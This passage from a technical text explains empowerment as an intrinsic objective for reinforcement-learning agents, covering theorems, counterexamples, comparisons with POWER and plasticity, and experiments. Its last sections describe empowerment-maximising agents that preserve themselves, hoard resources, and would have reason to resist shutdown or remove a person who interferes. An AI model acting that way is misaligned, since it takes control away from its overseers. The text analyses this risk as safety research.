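A central position is useful only if it helps the agent earn more reward. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, proved an early result connecting central position to reward. In their setting, an agent learns skills without a reward, and an adversary then chooses the reward function that is hardest for it. The agent is judged on the sum of two quantities. The first is regret, the difference between its return and the best return it could have earned. The second measures how much it adapts, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of states it visits after and before adapting. The starting behaviour that minimises this sum in the worst case is the average behaviour of the skills that maximise mutual information. This average is the forecast q from the previous formula,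 which minimises the distance to the farthest policy.

The skills are less useful than their average. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that every skill is the best policy for some reward, but that the skills generally do not include the best policy for every reward. Under a mild condition, there are at most as many distinct skills as states. The 5 by 5 grid therefore has at most 25 skills, but as many as 5²⁵ policies, or about 3 × 10¹⁷, might be optimal for some reward. The theorem also assumes that the agent can adapt by moving directly to a new distribution over states, which real learning algorithms cannot do. They call this model of learning somewhat unrealistic.

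The result also doesn't show where an agent should wait for its task. The lowest worst-case loss equals the mutual information, so it is higher at a more empowered starting point. More futures are reachable from there, and regret is measured against the best of them.

Ji and colleagues extend the geometry to every possible starting state and replace the worst case with an average. When the reward arrives, their agent simply picks the best of the skills it has already learned. Its expected success from a starting state is

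J(s₀) = average over r of max over z of (expected reward of skill z)

where r is a reward function drawn from a reward prior, a probability distribution over the rewards that the agent may later face. The prior gives every state an independent reward from a normal distribution with mean zero and, in the simplest version, a variance equal to the number of states. With this variance, dividing each state into two equal halves does not change the distribution of returns. A fixed behaviour earns zero on average, so J measures only what the agent gains from being able to choose. In a finite world,

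J(s₀) ≥ I(Z; S₊ | s₀) / (c√(2π)), with c ≈ 0.8

The average return is therefore at least about half the mutual information in nats (the unit for natural logarithms), or about a third of the mutual information in bits. This bound holds for any set of skills. When the set maximizes the mutual information, the mutual information equals the potential empowerment of s₀.

The proof relates both return and information to the distance d between the states that a skill visits and the states that the skills visit on average. Suppose the agent can either use that skill or pick one at random. Over all possible rewards, each option earns zero on average. If the agent always takes the better option, it earns on average half the absolute difference between the two, because max(x, y) = ½(x + y) + ½|x − y|. For normally distributed rewards, this average is d/√(2π), and the best skill must do at least as well.

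The other half of the proof shows that skills can convey a lot of information only if they lead to very different states. Mutual information is an average of Kullback–Leibler divergences, and each is at most ln(1 + x), where x measures the squared differences between two distributions. Since ln(1 + x) never exceeds c√x for a constant c, the mutual information is at most c times the root mean square of d. An agent whose skills convey a lot of information can therefore expect one of them to suit the reward.

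The guarantee is often far below the agent's average return. With four targets that the agent can reach without fail, the guarantee is 0.69 and the average return is 2.06. With 100 such targets, the guarantee is 2.3 and the average return is about 25. In experiments with small worlds, Ji and colleagues also found that the guarantee became looser as the number of targets grew, and tighter as actions became more reliable.

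### More information but a lower return

A minimum return for each state is not enough to determine which of two states is better. Ji and colleagues give an example with two starting states. From the "two-way" state, the agent can reach either of two targets with certainty. From the "three-way" state, it can aim at any of three targets, but it reaches the intended one only 77% of the time and each of the others about 12% of the time.

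The two-way state has more empowerment, at 1 bit compared with 0.57 for the three-way state. But if the task is to reach the third target, the agent has a 77% chance of success from the three-way state and none from the two-way state. The table gives the best skill's average return, first on Ji and colleagues' reward scale, where the variance equals the number of targets, and then with a variance of 1 everywhere. The last row changes their example slightly.

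| Starting state | Empowerment | Return, variance = number of targets | Return, variance = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two targets, always reached | 1.00 bits | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Three targets, reached 77% of the time | 0.57 bits | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Three targets, reached 80% of the time | 0.66 bits | 1.03 | 0.59 |

In the original example, the three-way state gives a higher return only because its rewards have a larger scale. With equal scales, the two-way state's return is slightly higher. But when the reliability rises to 80%, the three-way state gives the higher return on both scales and still has much less empowerment. The conclusion therefore still holds, though the margin is small.

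Empowerment and return diverge because unreliability reduces them by different amounts. Return is proportional to the probability of success, so an agent that succeeds three times out of four gets three quarters of the reward on average. Capacity falls much faster, as in the binary channel that lost more than four fifths of its capacity when it flipped one symbol in four. An agent that maximises empowerment will therefore tend to prefer a few reliable options to a larger number of fairly reliable ones, even when the larger number would give it a higher return.

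### Many skills in a small space

The theorem assumes that the reward for each state is drawn separately, so two neighbouring states are as likely to differ in reward as two distant ones. Few real tasks are like this. For example, putting a cup a millimetre to the left of the middle of a shelf is almost as good as putting it exactly in the middle.

In a continuous world, this difference can make empowerment useless as a guide. Ji and colleagues calculate how little an agent gains from distinguishable skills that end very close together. Suppose 1,024 skills lead to different points within a millimetre of one location. With γ = 0.99, they convey 9.9 bits. If the reward changes by at most one unit per metre, the returns of any two of these skills differ by at most 0.002. With infinitely many skills in the same space, empowerment is infinite, but the difference in return is still at most 0.002.

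Added noise makes empowerment a good guide to return only if the scale of the noise matches the distance over which the reward changes. A millimetre is negligible when placing a cup on a shelf but not when fitting a key into a lock, so the right amount of noise depends on the task.

A finite world with very small cells has the same problem. The theorem still holds, but only for rewards that change randomly from one cell to the next.

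### Tasks that favour some states

The reward prior in the theorem also treats all states alike. Ji and colleagues also consider rewards that vary more in some directions than in others. The guaranteed return then shrinks because it is multiplied by the square root of the smallest variance. If rewards do not vary at all in some direction, the guarantee is zero.

The actual gain from empowerment can also be zero. Suppose an agent can choose among K targets and reach any of them perfectly, which gives it γ log₂ K bits of empowerment. If each possible task gives the same reward at every target, all skills earn the same return and the agent gains nothing from being able to choose. Increasing K raises its empowerment without limit but doesn't increase its return.

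Seeking empowerment can harm an agent when it has to decide where to wait for its task. Belikov warns that such an agent may get stuck playing with a switch that has many settings. A dial with 1,024 distinguishable settings offers 10 bits of empowerment, while a valve that is either open or closed offers 1 bit. If all the later tasks concern the valve, an agent that goes to the dial has not prepared for any of them. Belikov also warns that an agent with a notebook may learn to write random symbols in it, because every symbol is a perceptible effect of its actions.

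Ji and colleagues describe their theorem as a partial answer to the AI Empowerment Hypothesis and conclude that the hypothesis is not true in general for current definitions of empowerment. Their counterexamples are deliberately extreme, so they do not show how often empowerment misleads agents in practice. But the conditions behind them are ordinary, since physical space is continuous and people care much more about some things than others.

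### Choosing which outcomes count

Designers can prevent the agent from preferring the dial by leaving it out of the calculation. One objection is that choosing which variables to include puts goals back into an objective that was supposed to work without them. As Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out, the formula for empowerment contains no goal variable. Any knowledge of what matters has to enter through the agent's actions, its sensors or the horizon.

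In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, for example, Ji and colleagues counted only a ball's position in one robot task and only the positions of the cubes in another. These choices build in the knowledge that future tasks will be about balls or cubes, which the agent cannot discover from the dynamics of the world.

The usual reply is that designers know something about future tasks without knowing the tasks themselves. The designer of a warehouse robot may not know which box the robot will have to move next, but does know that the positions of boxes will matter, unlike the pattern of dust on the floor. Measuring empowerment only over box positions is a rough reward prior, which assumes that rewards depend on where the boxes are without favouring any arrangement.

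This reply supports a more modest version of the hypothesis, in which empowerment is a way to prepare for many tasks of a kind the designers have specified, rather than a universal utility. It is most useful when the designers know which variables matter but not which values of those variables will be desirable. If they know enough to write down a full prior over rewards, they can average the best achievable return over it directly, as Alexander Turner and colleagues do with a measure called POWER.

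An agent may still look after a variable that its objective leaves out. In Crafter, where only the inventory counted, the agent's policy could still observe health and hunger. A dead character cannot change its inventory, so the agent has a reason to keep its character alive. An agent has no such reason to look after variables that don't affect the ones that count. If the warehouse robot's designer forgets to include the people in the building, the robot's objective gives it no reason to avoid them unless they affect its control over the boxes.

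Less obvious settings can also change what the agent prefers. In Salge and colleagues' pendulum simulations, the empowerment calculation included a limit on the motor's power. The agent swung the pendulum upright when the limit was low, but left it hanging at some higher limits. The hanging position also had high empowerment at those limits, because a strong motor can easily move the pendulum from there to any other position. A designer therefore cannot predict the preferred state from the machine alone, without knowing how strong the calculation assumes the motor to be.

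### The price of staying ready

The theorem about return takes the starting state as given and doesn't count the steps needed to reach it. On the 5 by 5 grid, an agent in a corner is on average 4 steps from a randomly chosen cell, while an agent in the centre is 2.4 steps away. Walking from the corner to the centre takes 4 steps and shortens the later trip by an average of 1.6. This is worthwhile if the agent has nothing else to do before its task arrives, but not if every step counts.

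The agent also has to repeat the trip to the centre after every task. Suppose tasks arrive one after another without a pause, each sending the agent to a random cell. An agent that starts each task where it finished the last one needs 3.2 steps per task on average, while one that returns to the centre after each task needs 4.8. Returning to the centre therefore helps when there is idle time between tasks, or when a quick response matters more than the total number of steps.

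The standard empowerment objective has no term for effort. Belikov proposes to account for some effort by adding the agent's energy to the state. Each action uses energy, and when little is left, the motors become noisy or some actions stop working. Low energy therefore reduces empowerment, which gives the agent a reason to save energy and to recharge. This discourages effort only when it reduces the agent's own control within its horizon. If the owner pays for the electricity and the supply never runs out, the agent has no reason to use less of it.

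### A test with pre-training

A more direct test of the hypothesis is to train an agent on empowerment first and then give it a task. Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, did this in a grid where an agent could move in four directions or wait. They calculated the empowerment of every cell and trained a policy with these values as rewards. They then trained this policy to reach a goal and compared it with one trained from scratch.

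For the simpler learning algorithms, Schneider and colleagues trained a separate agent for every possible goal cell, which took 835 training runs per algorithm. The goals therefore included cells with low empowerment as well as high, which avoids a weakness of the early demonstrations. The setup also matches the conditions of Ji and colleagues' theorem fairly well, since the world is finite and the tasks are spread evenly over its states. However, the theorem is about the state in which an agent waits, while the experiment tests the policy with which it begins to learn.

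The clearest gains came with REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that makes actions more likely when high returns follow them. Agents pre-trained with empowerment needed less experience to learn to reach their goals than agents that started from scratch. The advantage remained when Schneider and colleagues added a baseline, a standard technique that makes REINFORCE's updates less erratic. It also appeared in a version of the grid where the agent sometimes slipped sideways. These comparisons count only the experience the agent needed after it received its goal. Leaving out pre-training is reasonable if many tasks will share it.

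Schneider and colleagues also compared two ways to use empowerment. One policy sought out cells with high empowerment. The other acted according to the distribution that achieves the channel capacity, which spread it across the reachable cells without favouring the empowered ones. Both learned faster than agents without pre-training, and the policy that sought empowered cells learned fastest. So part of the benefit comes from just learning to move around the grid, and seeking empowerment adds to it. Schneider and colleagues identify the capacity-achieving policy as the best starting point according to the 2021 theorem, but it came second when a real learning algorithm replaced the theorem's idealised one.

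The choice of horizon affected the results as the definition would suggest. Pre-training helped less when the horizon was very short, and performance also fell when it was too long. At 32 steps, the values were nearly uniform across the grid. To avoid having to find the right horizon for each world, Schneider and colleagues added up the empowerment for all horizons and gave the longer ones less weight:

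E_λ(s) = Σ over k of λᵏ Eₖ₊₁(s)

where Eₖ₊₁ is empowerment with a horizon of k + 1 steps. They set λ to 0.95 throughout and found that its exact value made little difference. This removes one of the choices that otherwise depend on the world, although the designers still decided that only the agent's position would count.

The gains from pre-training were smaller with more advanced algorithms, including an actor-critic method, which learns to predict returns while it improves its policy. With two other algorithms, PPO and DQN, the agent saw images of the grid that included a randomly chosen goal. Pre-training brought no clear improvement with PPO, a widely used policy-learning algorithm, but did no harm. It sped up learning with DQN, which learns the value of each action, and somewhat improved final performance.

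Schneider and colleagues suggest that empowerment pre-training stabilises learning, and that advanced algorithms benefit less because they already have other ways to do this. If so, much of the benefit in the grid came from compensating for the weaknesses of simple algorithms. The researchers expect larger gains in complex worlds, where learning is less stable, but they did not test this. DQN's improved final performance does not fit this explanation easily, since DQN is one of the algorithms that should have benefited least.

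## How empowerment differs from other measures of readiness

There are other ways besides empowerment to judge how well placed an agent is before it learns its task, including economists' methods for ranking sets of options and other measures from reinforcement learning. Many of these use information that empowerment leaves out about the possible tasks, and they sometimes rank states in the opposite order. Four small cases show where the rankings differ. In each case, the agent learns its task, acts once and then stays with the outcome. It receives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure.

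- Random buttons: The agent can press any of eight buttons, but each one lights one of eight lamps at random. The task is to light a particular lamp, and all eight lamps are equally likely to be the target.
- State X: The agent can choose any of eight outcomes, but no task rewards any of them.
- State Y: The agent can choose either of two outcomes. Every task rewards the same one.
- The landing: A robot can drive to any of four rooms on the ground floor. It cannot climb the stairs to the landing, but a person can carry it there. The task is to be in one of these five places, all equally likely.

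### Menus and future tastes

Economists use the word "menu" for a set of options from which a person will later choose one. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who think a menu is at least as good as any smaller menu it contains, and who may strictly prefer two menus combined to either one alone. He showed that such people choose as if they were uncertain about their own future tastes. The value of a menu M is then

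V(M) = Σ over t of p(t) × max over x in M of u(x, t)

where p(t) is the probability that the person will have taste t, and u(x, t) is the value of item x to someone with that taste. In other words, a menu is worth the expected value of its best item once the person's tastes are known.

Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, gives the example of Jill, a graduate who might turn out to prefer teaching or civil engineering. Suppose she has a 60% chance of preferring engineering, and the career she prefers is worth 1 and the other 0. A menu with only engineering is worth 0.6, one with only teaching is worth 0.4, and one with both is worth 1. If she were certain to prefer engineering, adding teaching would be worth nothing. A third career she will never prefer adds nothing in either case.

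If tasks replace tastes, this measures preparedness directly. State X is worth 0 and state Y is worth 1. But someone has to supply the possible tasks and their probabilities. Even a person's own choices between menus do not fully reveal the probabilities, because halving the probability of a taste and doubling all its values leaves every menu's value unchanged. In *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini extended Kreps's analysis to a richer set of choices and so identified a unique set of possible tastes.

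Foster also describes a rule that needs no probabilities. It ranks one menu at least as high as another only if the first is at least as good under every possible taste. The rule ranks state Y above state X because Y is better for every task. But it cannot rank Jill's two single-career menus, and if her preferences could be anything, it can only rank a menu above its own subsets.

### Counting options

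Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, ranked menus by the freedom they offer without using preferences. They started from three axioms:

1. All menus with only one item offer the same freedom.
2. A menu with two items offers more freedom than a menu with only one of them.
3. Adding the same new item to two menus does not change which of them offers more freedom.

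Each axiom seems plausible, but together they imply that freedom is just the number of items on the menu. For example, a menu with only a train offers as much freedom as a menu with only a bus, and they remain equal when a bicycle is added to both. By the same argument, a menu with a bus and a bicycle offers as much freedom as one with a bus and a car. All menus with two items therefore offer the same freedom. A menu with a train and a bus offers more freedom than one with only the bus, and adding a bicycle to both shows that three items offer more freedom than two. The same argument extends to larger menus.

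In a deterministic world, empowerment depends only on how many distinguishable states the agent can reach, so it ranks states exactly as the counting rule ranks their menus of outcomes. State X has an empowerment of 3 bits and state Y has 1 bit.

When actions have random results, 2 to the power of E(s) is an effective number of options rather than a simple count. From one state, an agent could aim for any of three targets but reached the one it chose only 77% of the time. That state had 0.57 bits of empowerment, or about 1.5 effective options.

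The economist Amartya Sen objected to counting options because their worth matters as well as their number. Under the counting rule, which Foster calls profoundly arbitrary, three terrible jobs count as much as three excellent ones. Sen's own approach, as Foster describes it, focuses on people's real freedom to achieve things that they value and have reason to value. Sen's objection also applies to empowerment, which is higher in state X, with its eight useless outcomes, than in state Y, with its two outcomes.

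Counting is easier to defend when nobody knows anything about the later task. Kenneth Arrow's version of Kreps's idea, which Foster discusses, assigns a probability to each possible preference. It can reduce to counting if all preference orderings are possible and equally likely. For example, suppose the value of each outcome is an independent random number between 0 and 1. The best of k outcomes is then worth k/(k + 1) on average, which is 0.67 for two outcomes and 0.89 for eight. So empowerment ranks states correctly in a deterministic world if every outcome is equally likely to be valuable, though designers usually know more than that about the later task.

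### POWER and the reward prior

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, defined a measure called POWER, which applies the same idea to agents that act over many steps:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [ V*(s, R) − R(s) ]

Here R is a reward function drawn from the reward prior, and V*(s, R) is the highest expected sum of discounted rewards that the agent can earn from state s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent receives this reward in s whatever it does next. The factor in front turns the remaining sum into an average reward per step.

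Unlike empowerment, POWER is defined only relative to a prior over reward functions. Turner and colleagues use it to prove that most reward functions favour states with more options. But if the prior rewards only one state, that state has the most POWER, even if the agent can never leave it.

In the four small cases, where the outcome lasts, POWER equals Kreps's value with reward functions in place of tastes. State X has a POWER of 0 and state Y has 1, the reverse of their order by empowerment. But if the reward for each outcome is an independent random number between 0 and 1, X has a POWER of 0.89 and Y has 0.67. Designers who are unsure which prior is right can average the two. X then has the higher POWER only if they give the random rewards a probability of more than 82%.

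Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, considers an AI that has to act before a person tells it its objective. He proposes that the AI maximise its expected performance over a range of plausible objectives. He also thinks POWER measures an agent's power better than empowerment does.

One reason to prefer POWER is that it accounts for how long an agent can keep an outcome. Turner and colleagues compare three kinds of state, again with independent rewards between 0 and 1. An agent in a dead end has a POWER of 0.5, the average reward. An agent that can stay put or move to a neighbouring state and stay there has a POWER of 0.67, the average of the higher of two rewards. If the neighbouring state instead sends the agent back after one step, the agent can collect that state's reward only every other step, and with γ = 0.5 its POWER is 0.61. Empowerment is 1 bit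 in both of the last two cases at every horizon, because the agent can choose which of the two states it will be in at the end of the horizon.

Empowerment can also miss choices made along the way. Suppose two houses each serve two dishes at lunch and two at dinner. In the first house, an agent can choose freely at both meals, while in the second, its lunch determines its dinner. Empowerment is 1 bit in both houses, whether the horizon ends at lunch or at dinner. If each dish's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the best total averages 1.33 in the first house and 1.23 in the second. Turner and colleagues give an example with this structure. They suggest that empowerment could account for the difference by measuring influence over the whole path, as the closed-loop version by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues does.

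POWER and empowerment share the weakness of assuming that the agent can find the best policy. Some policy would lead a reader to buy the winning lottery ticket, but as Turner and colleagues point out, it seems wrong to say that the reader has the power to win the lottery. They describe a state with an astronomically large number of actions, where two actions each lead to a different outcome and all the others lead to a third. An agent that learns by trying actions at random will almost certainly never find those two. Both measures still count all three outcomes as available, so empowerment is about 1.58 bits. Turner and colleagues therefore also define a version of POWER that uses the best policy the agent knows about.

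### Reachability

A simpler measure of readiness lists the states an agent could reach. Turner and colleagues define the reachable set after an action as every state that has a positive probability of occurring. This definition does not distinguish states the agent can choose from states that occur by chance. An agent at the random buttons can reach eight lamps in this sense, just as an agent in state X can reach eight outcomes.

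Ringstrom and Schrater (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes*, instead calculate the best probability of completing a given goal without breaking any constraints:

κ(s) = max over a of [ f₁(s, a) + f₂(s, a) × Σ p(s′ | s, a) κ(s′) ]

Here f₁ is the probability that the agent completes the goal at this step without breaking a constraint, and f₂ is the probability that it has neither completed the goal nor broken a constraint, and so can continue. In the main example, a honey badger has to bring honey and flowers to a friend without dying, for instance from thirst. At the random buttons, κ is 1/8 for each lamp, while in state X it is 1 for each of the eight outcomes.

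This calculation needs a goal but no reward function. Ringstrom and Schrater argue that an agent can reuse these probabilities when its task changes, whereas values calculated for a particular reward function may no longer apply. But the calculation gives a separate number for each goal, so someone has to decide how much each goal matters before ranking two states that are good for different goals. The same is true of the measures of human power that use attainment.

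### Surprise and novelty

Curiosity objectives reward an agent for surprising observations. A common measure of surprise is −log₂ p̂(o), where p̂(o) is the probability the agent's model assigned to observation o. Novelty objectives reward the agent for visiting states it has rarely seen.

Each press of a random button produces 3 bits of surprise, even if the agent knows the probabilities exactly. An agent that maximises surprise may therefore never stop pressing it, although it can't control which lamp lights up. A novelty reward would fade once the agent had seen every lamp many times.

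For an agent with a perfect model, the average surprise is H(O | A), the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the action is known. Empowerment subtracts this quantity from H(O), so the unpredictability that attracts a surprise-seeking agent counts against a state's empowerment.

Exploration can nevertheless give an agent more control later. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, use a T-shaped maze to argue that exploration increases empowerment and that empowerment in turn makes exploration possible. The agent can go left, go right or look at a cue. Suppose one arm contains cheese and the other gives a shock, and the agent does not know which. If the cue reveals where the cheese is, looking at it raises the agent's control over which one it gets from 0 bits to 1 bit. Seeing the cue also produces 1 bit of surprise, but so does watching a coin toss that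 has no bearing on what the agent can do.

### Outcomes that other people control

If the robot on the ground floor is alone, its empowerment is 2 bits for the four rooms, and the landing does not contribute. Suppose that half the time a person carries it to the landing, whichever room it is heading for. It might then end up in any of five places, but its empowerment falls to 1 bit, because half the time its final position does not depend on which room it chose.

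| Case | Possible outcomes | Empowerment | Average surprise with a perfect model | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random buttons | 8 | 0 bits | 3 bits | 0.125 |
| State X | 8 | 3 bits | 0 bits | 0 |
| State Y | 2 | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 |
| Robot alone | 4 | 2 bits | 0 bits | 0.8 |
| Robot carried half the time | 5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.5 |

If the task were always to be on the landing, the person would raise the robot's POWER from 0 to 0.5 but still halve its empowerment. POWER includes rewards that the agent would receive whatever it did, while empowerment includes only what the agent's actions determine. A designer who wants the task done would count help from other people as part of being prepared.

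If the robot can ring a bell that makes the person carry the robot upstairs, and the person otherwise leaves it alone, it can choose among five places, so its empowerment changes again, to 2.32 bits. The calculation does not distinguish between the robot climbing the stairs and getting a person to carry it.

The landing may also be an excellent place to wait. If the robot could drive from there to any of eight upstairs rooms, the landing would have 3 bits of empowerment, however the robot got there. A person deciding where to put the robot could use this value, but the robot on its own could not act on it.

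### Plasticity

An agent that waits for instructions also has to respond to them when they arrive. Abel and colleagues define plasticity as the directed information from an agent's observations to its actions. An agent that always does the same thing or follows a fixed plan has zero plasticity. Every agent in a deterministic world also has zero plasticity, because its actions determine its observations.

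At the random buttons, an agent can have up to 3 bits of plasticity per press by responding to each lamp with a different button. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (Lucas and Precup, 2026) presents an algorithm that maximises plasticity and tests it in a grid with two rooms. The agent could move freely in one room, while every action in the other took it to a random cell. It went to the random room. In a smaller world with two states, the algorithm found a policy with about 0.92 bits of plasticity and no effective empowerment. The policy always took one action in one state and the other action in the other, so the actions carried no information beyond what was already known from the state.

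Abel and colleagues prove that there is a limit to how much plasticity and effective empowerment an agent can have together:

effective empowerment + plasticity ≤ m

where m depends on the number of possible actions and observations and on the length of the period. The limit follows from the conservation law for the two flows of information, because their total cannot exceed what either sequence can carry.

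They illustrate the tension with a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the leftmost room, a coin toss determines whether the light is on, and the lever does nothing. The lever has more influence in each room to the right, and in the last room the mouse controls the light completely. If the coin's bias slowly changes, a mouse that stays in the last room can never detect the change.

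An agent awaiting instructions needs plasticity because an instruction is an observation that should change what it does. If eight tasks are equally likely, 3 bits have to pass from the instruction to the agent's actions. It also needs enough control to bring about eight different outcomes. According to Abel and colleagues, an agent needs enough plasticity to adapt and enough empowerment to steer.

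The theorem limits plasticity and empowerment jointly only when both are measured over the same periods of actions and observations, so Abel and colleagues suggest that an agent could alternate between phases of high plasticity and high empowerment. The limit also concerns effective empowerment, while an agent waiting for instructions needs potential empowerment. If the agent follows instructions perfectly, they determine its actions, so its effective empowerment is zero and the person giving the instructions has the control. Abel and colleagues prove more generally that when two parties interact, the plasticity of one equals the empowerment of the other.

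### What each measure assumes about the task

| Measure | What makes a state or behaviour score highly | Assumption about the future task |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for flexibility | The best available option is valuable on average | The possible tastes or tasks have known probabilities and values |
| Option counting | Many options are available | Every option is equally likely to matter |
| Empowerment | The agent's actions reliably determine what it perceives | Success depends on control over perceptible outcomes, and no outcome matters more than another |
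| POWER | The best policy earns a high average reward | Rewards follow a known prior, and the agent will find the best policy |
| Reachability | The agent has a high chance of completing a given goal | The task will be one of a known set of goals |
| Surprise and novelty | Observations are unexpected or unfamiliar | New experience will turn out to be useful |
| Plasticity | Observations strongly influence the agent's actions | The task will require the agent to respond to what it observes |

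## What agents that maximise their own empowerment do

In experiments, agents that maximise their own empowerment stay alive, clear obstacles, collect materials and then wait, although they receive no reward for doing so. These tendencies could be useful in a robot waiting for a task, but dangerous in a machine that people may need to stop.

### Early demonstrations

In 2011, Jung and colleagues had an agent control a simulated pendulum with a motor too weak to lift it in one turn. The agent always took the action that led to the state with the highest three-step empowerment. It swung the pendulum back and forth until it had enough energy, then raised it and held it upright, much as a controller optimised for this goal did. In another test, the agent kept a simulated bicycle up for 20 seconds from a wide range of starting angles. Once the bicycle falls, it stays down whatever the agent does,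 so the agent's empowerment is zero.

The researchers helped these agents by choosing the horizon, the noise and the length of a time step for each problem through trial and error. For a simulated gymnast that had to swing up into a handstand, they also supplied a ready-made balancing action that worked only close to the handstand.

In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) let an agent rebuild its surroundings, a small world of blocks inspired by the game Minecraft. The agent could move, pick up one block at a time, and put the block down or destroy it. For each possible next state, the program sampled 1,000 random sequences of 15 actions and counted the different positions they led to. The agent took the action leading to the state with the highest count.

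The resulting structures depended on the agent's body. An agent that could climb one block at a time dug down and used the blocks to build staircases. A flying agent destroyed blocks, which were only obstacles to it. An agent that could neither climb nor fly usually stayed where it was, because it could not have climbed out of a hole it dug. The climber and the flyer each made a world that suited its own body better than the other's.

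Salge and colleagues then added lava, which killed the agent if the two were adjacent. When a stream of lava cut the agent off from a larger area, it usually fetched a block and built a bridge. Each step raised its empowerment, so it did this without planning the whole bridge. In another world, lava slowly spread over the ground. The agent hardly reacted at first, because the distant lava blocked few of the positions it could reach in 15 steps. Later it made an island, dug a sealed cave, or stopped the flow with a dam and a trench, and it survived in all of the roughly 50 runs.

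### Crafter without a reward

The agents in the block world had an exact model of their surroundings, so they did not have to learn that lava kills. In October 2026, Ji and colleagues tested their algorithm, SEE, with agents that had to learn from experience. The largest test was in Craftax-Classic, a fast version of Crafter. The agent sees only part of the world and has to eat, drink, gather materials, make tools and deal with enemies. The game records 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or making a pickaxe, but the agent received no reward for them.

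After a billion steps of training, the agents unlocked 7 to 8 achievements per episode, across five training runs that were each tested in 128 new worlds. The researchers report that the best earlier method without external rewards unlocked about 5.5 with the same amount of training. The comparison somewhat favours SEE, because its step count leaves out the extra simulation used to train its classifier, about 0.9 steps for every step counted. Exploration may also have helped the agents, since the term that discourages it had reached only 40% of its final weight by a billion steps.

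The achievement count covers the potential policy's 100 steps in each episode and up to 900 subsequent steps of a randomly chosen skill. In one episode shown by Ji and colleagues, the potential policy, which seeks empowerment, collected wood, built a crafting table and made a wooden sword. From that point, various skills led the agent to make a pickaxe, plant a tree, collect stone, build a furnace or defeat an enemy.

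Early in training, agents also built enclosures out of plants and crafting tables at night, when enemies appear. They learned to dodge and kill zombies and skeletons. The researchers interpret the enclosures as protective houses. But placing a plant or a table also changes the agent's inventory, so some of the building may be a by-product of skills that use up materials. The main examples of tool use, building and fighting each come from a single training run. Pictures from the other four runs also show structures, but the researchers selected them, so we can't use them to judge how often agents build.

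Empowerment here covered only the inventory, so a skill could convey information only by changing what the agent carried. This comes close to building an interest in materials into the agent. Survival is better evidence for the theory, since the calculation left out health. Ji and colleagues also trained an agent with a reward for every step it stayed alive. It learned to survive but not to do the more complex crafting, so crafting is not simply a side effect of survival.

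Achievements are still an imperfect sign of empowerment, because they stayed high even with the looser classifier that made the empowerment estimates collapse.

### Waiting beside the ball

The robot tasks separate seeking empowerment from using it more clearly.

| What empowerment counted | What the potential policy did | What the skills did |
|---|---|---|
| All 42 variables of the ant and ball | Walked to the centre of the arena and stayed | Spread out across the arena |
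| The ball's position | Walked to the ball and stayed close | Kicked and dribbled it in different directions |
| The positions of three cubes | Moved the gripper behind the cubes and stayed | Knocked the cubes in different directions |

Ji and colleagues describe the potential policy as building up empowerment and the skills as using it. An agent trained with the older method LatentGCE sometimes reached the ball too, but then kicked it into a corner, where there are fewer ways to move it.

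### Why survival and resources raise empowerment

A dead agent has no empowerment, so an action that might kill the agent within the horizon lowers its expected empowerment. The designers therefore don't have to add a penalty for dying. Resources such as wood raise empowerment by making more outcomes possible, as the key in the hallway did. A tool that lets an agent make one more independent yes-or-no change to the world doubles the number of distinguishable futures, which adds 1 bit of empowerment.

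An agent that maximises its own empowerment protects itself and collects resources, even if its eventual task requires neither. If people might want to switch it off or use the same resources, its objective gives it a reason to stop them.

Designers can limit this tendency by shortening the horizon. An agent has no reason to prevent a shutdown that will happen after the horizon ends, just as the agent in the block world had little reason to react to distant lava. But in Crafter, SEE's agents collected materials and made tools even with a fairly short horizon. With γ = 0.95, SEE looked 20 steps ahead on average, in episodes of up to 1,000 steps. The potential policy also took into account the empowerment of later states, which extended its horizon further.

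Another limit is to count only a few variables. This caps the agent's empowerment but does not restrict how the agent increases it. An agent whose empowerment covers a single lamp can never have more than 1 bit, however many resources it controls. But if it can set the lamp correctly only 99% of the time, it has 0.92 bits and can still gain by removing the source of error, which might be a person who sometimes uses the switch.

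### Control that is never spent

Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, imagine an agent at the edge of a cliff. It may prefer a place where it could jump, because jumping is another option, but it will not jump if it would break at the bottom or face a long climb back. Similarly, the block-world agent that could not climb kept the option of digging down but never used it, because its empowerment included all the places it could reach by digging, although it would have been trapped once it went down. Salge and colleagues point to a variant called sustainable empowerment, which counts only the states from which an agent could return.

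An agent with a task can stop collecting resources when it has enough to complete the task, but an agent that maximises potential empowerment has no such stopping point. Its returns diminish, since going from 1,000 futures to 2,000 adds only 1 bit, the same as going from two to four. But an agent with nothing else to do may still collect more resources for a very small gain.

In SEE, the agent starts to use its empowerment because the program switches to the skill policy. The potential policy's own objective would make it kick the ball only if the kick led to a more empowered state. That objective is reasonable for an agent waiting for a task, as long as another objective takes over when the task arrives.

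The problem is greater if empowerment remains part of the objective during the task. Suppose an agent maximises the discounted sum of task reward plus β times its empowerment, with γ = 0.99. Completing the task earns a single reward of 1 but uses up a tool that provides 3 bits of empowerment at every later step. The discounted loss is 3/(1 − 0.99) = 300 bits, so the agent will not use the tool if β is greater than 1/300.

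A small weight therefore limits the problem, although it may have to be very small. But it protects only what the task reward measures. If the agent can gain control without doing worse at its task, even a tiny weight gives it a reason to do so, however much this harms other people.

### Other agents as noise

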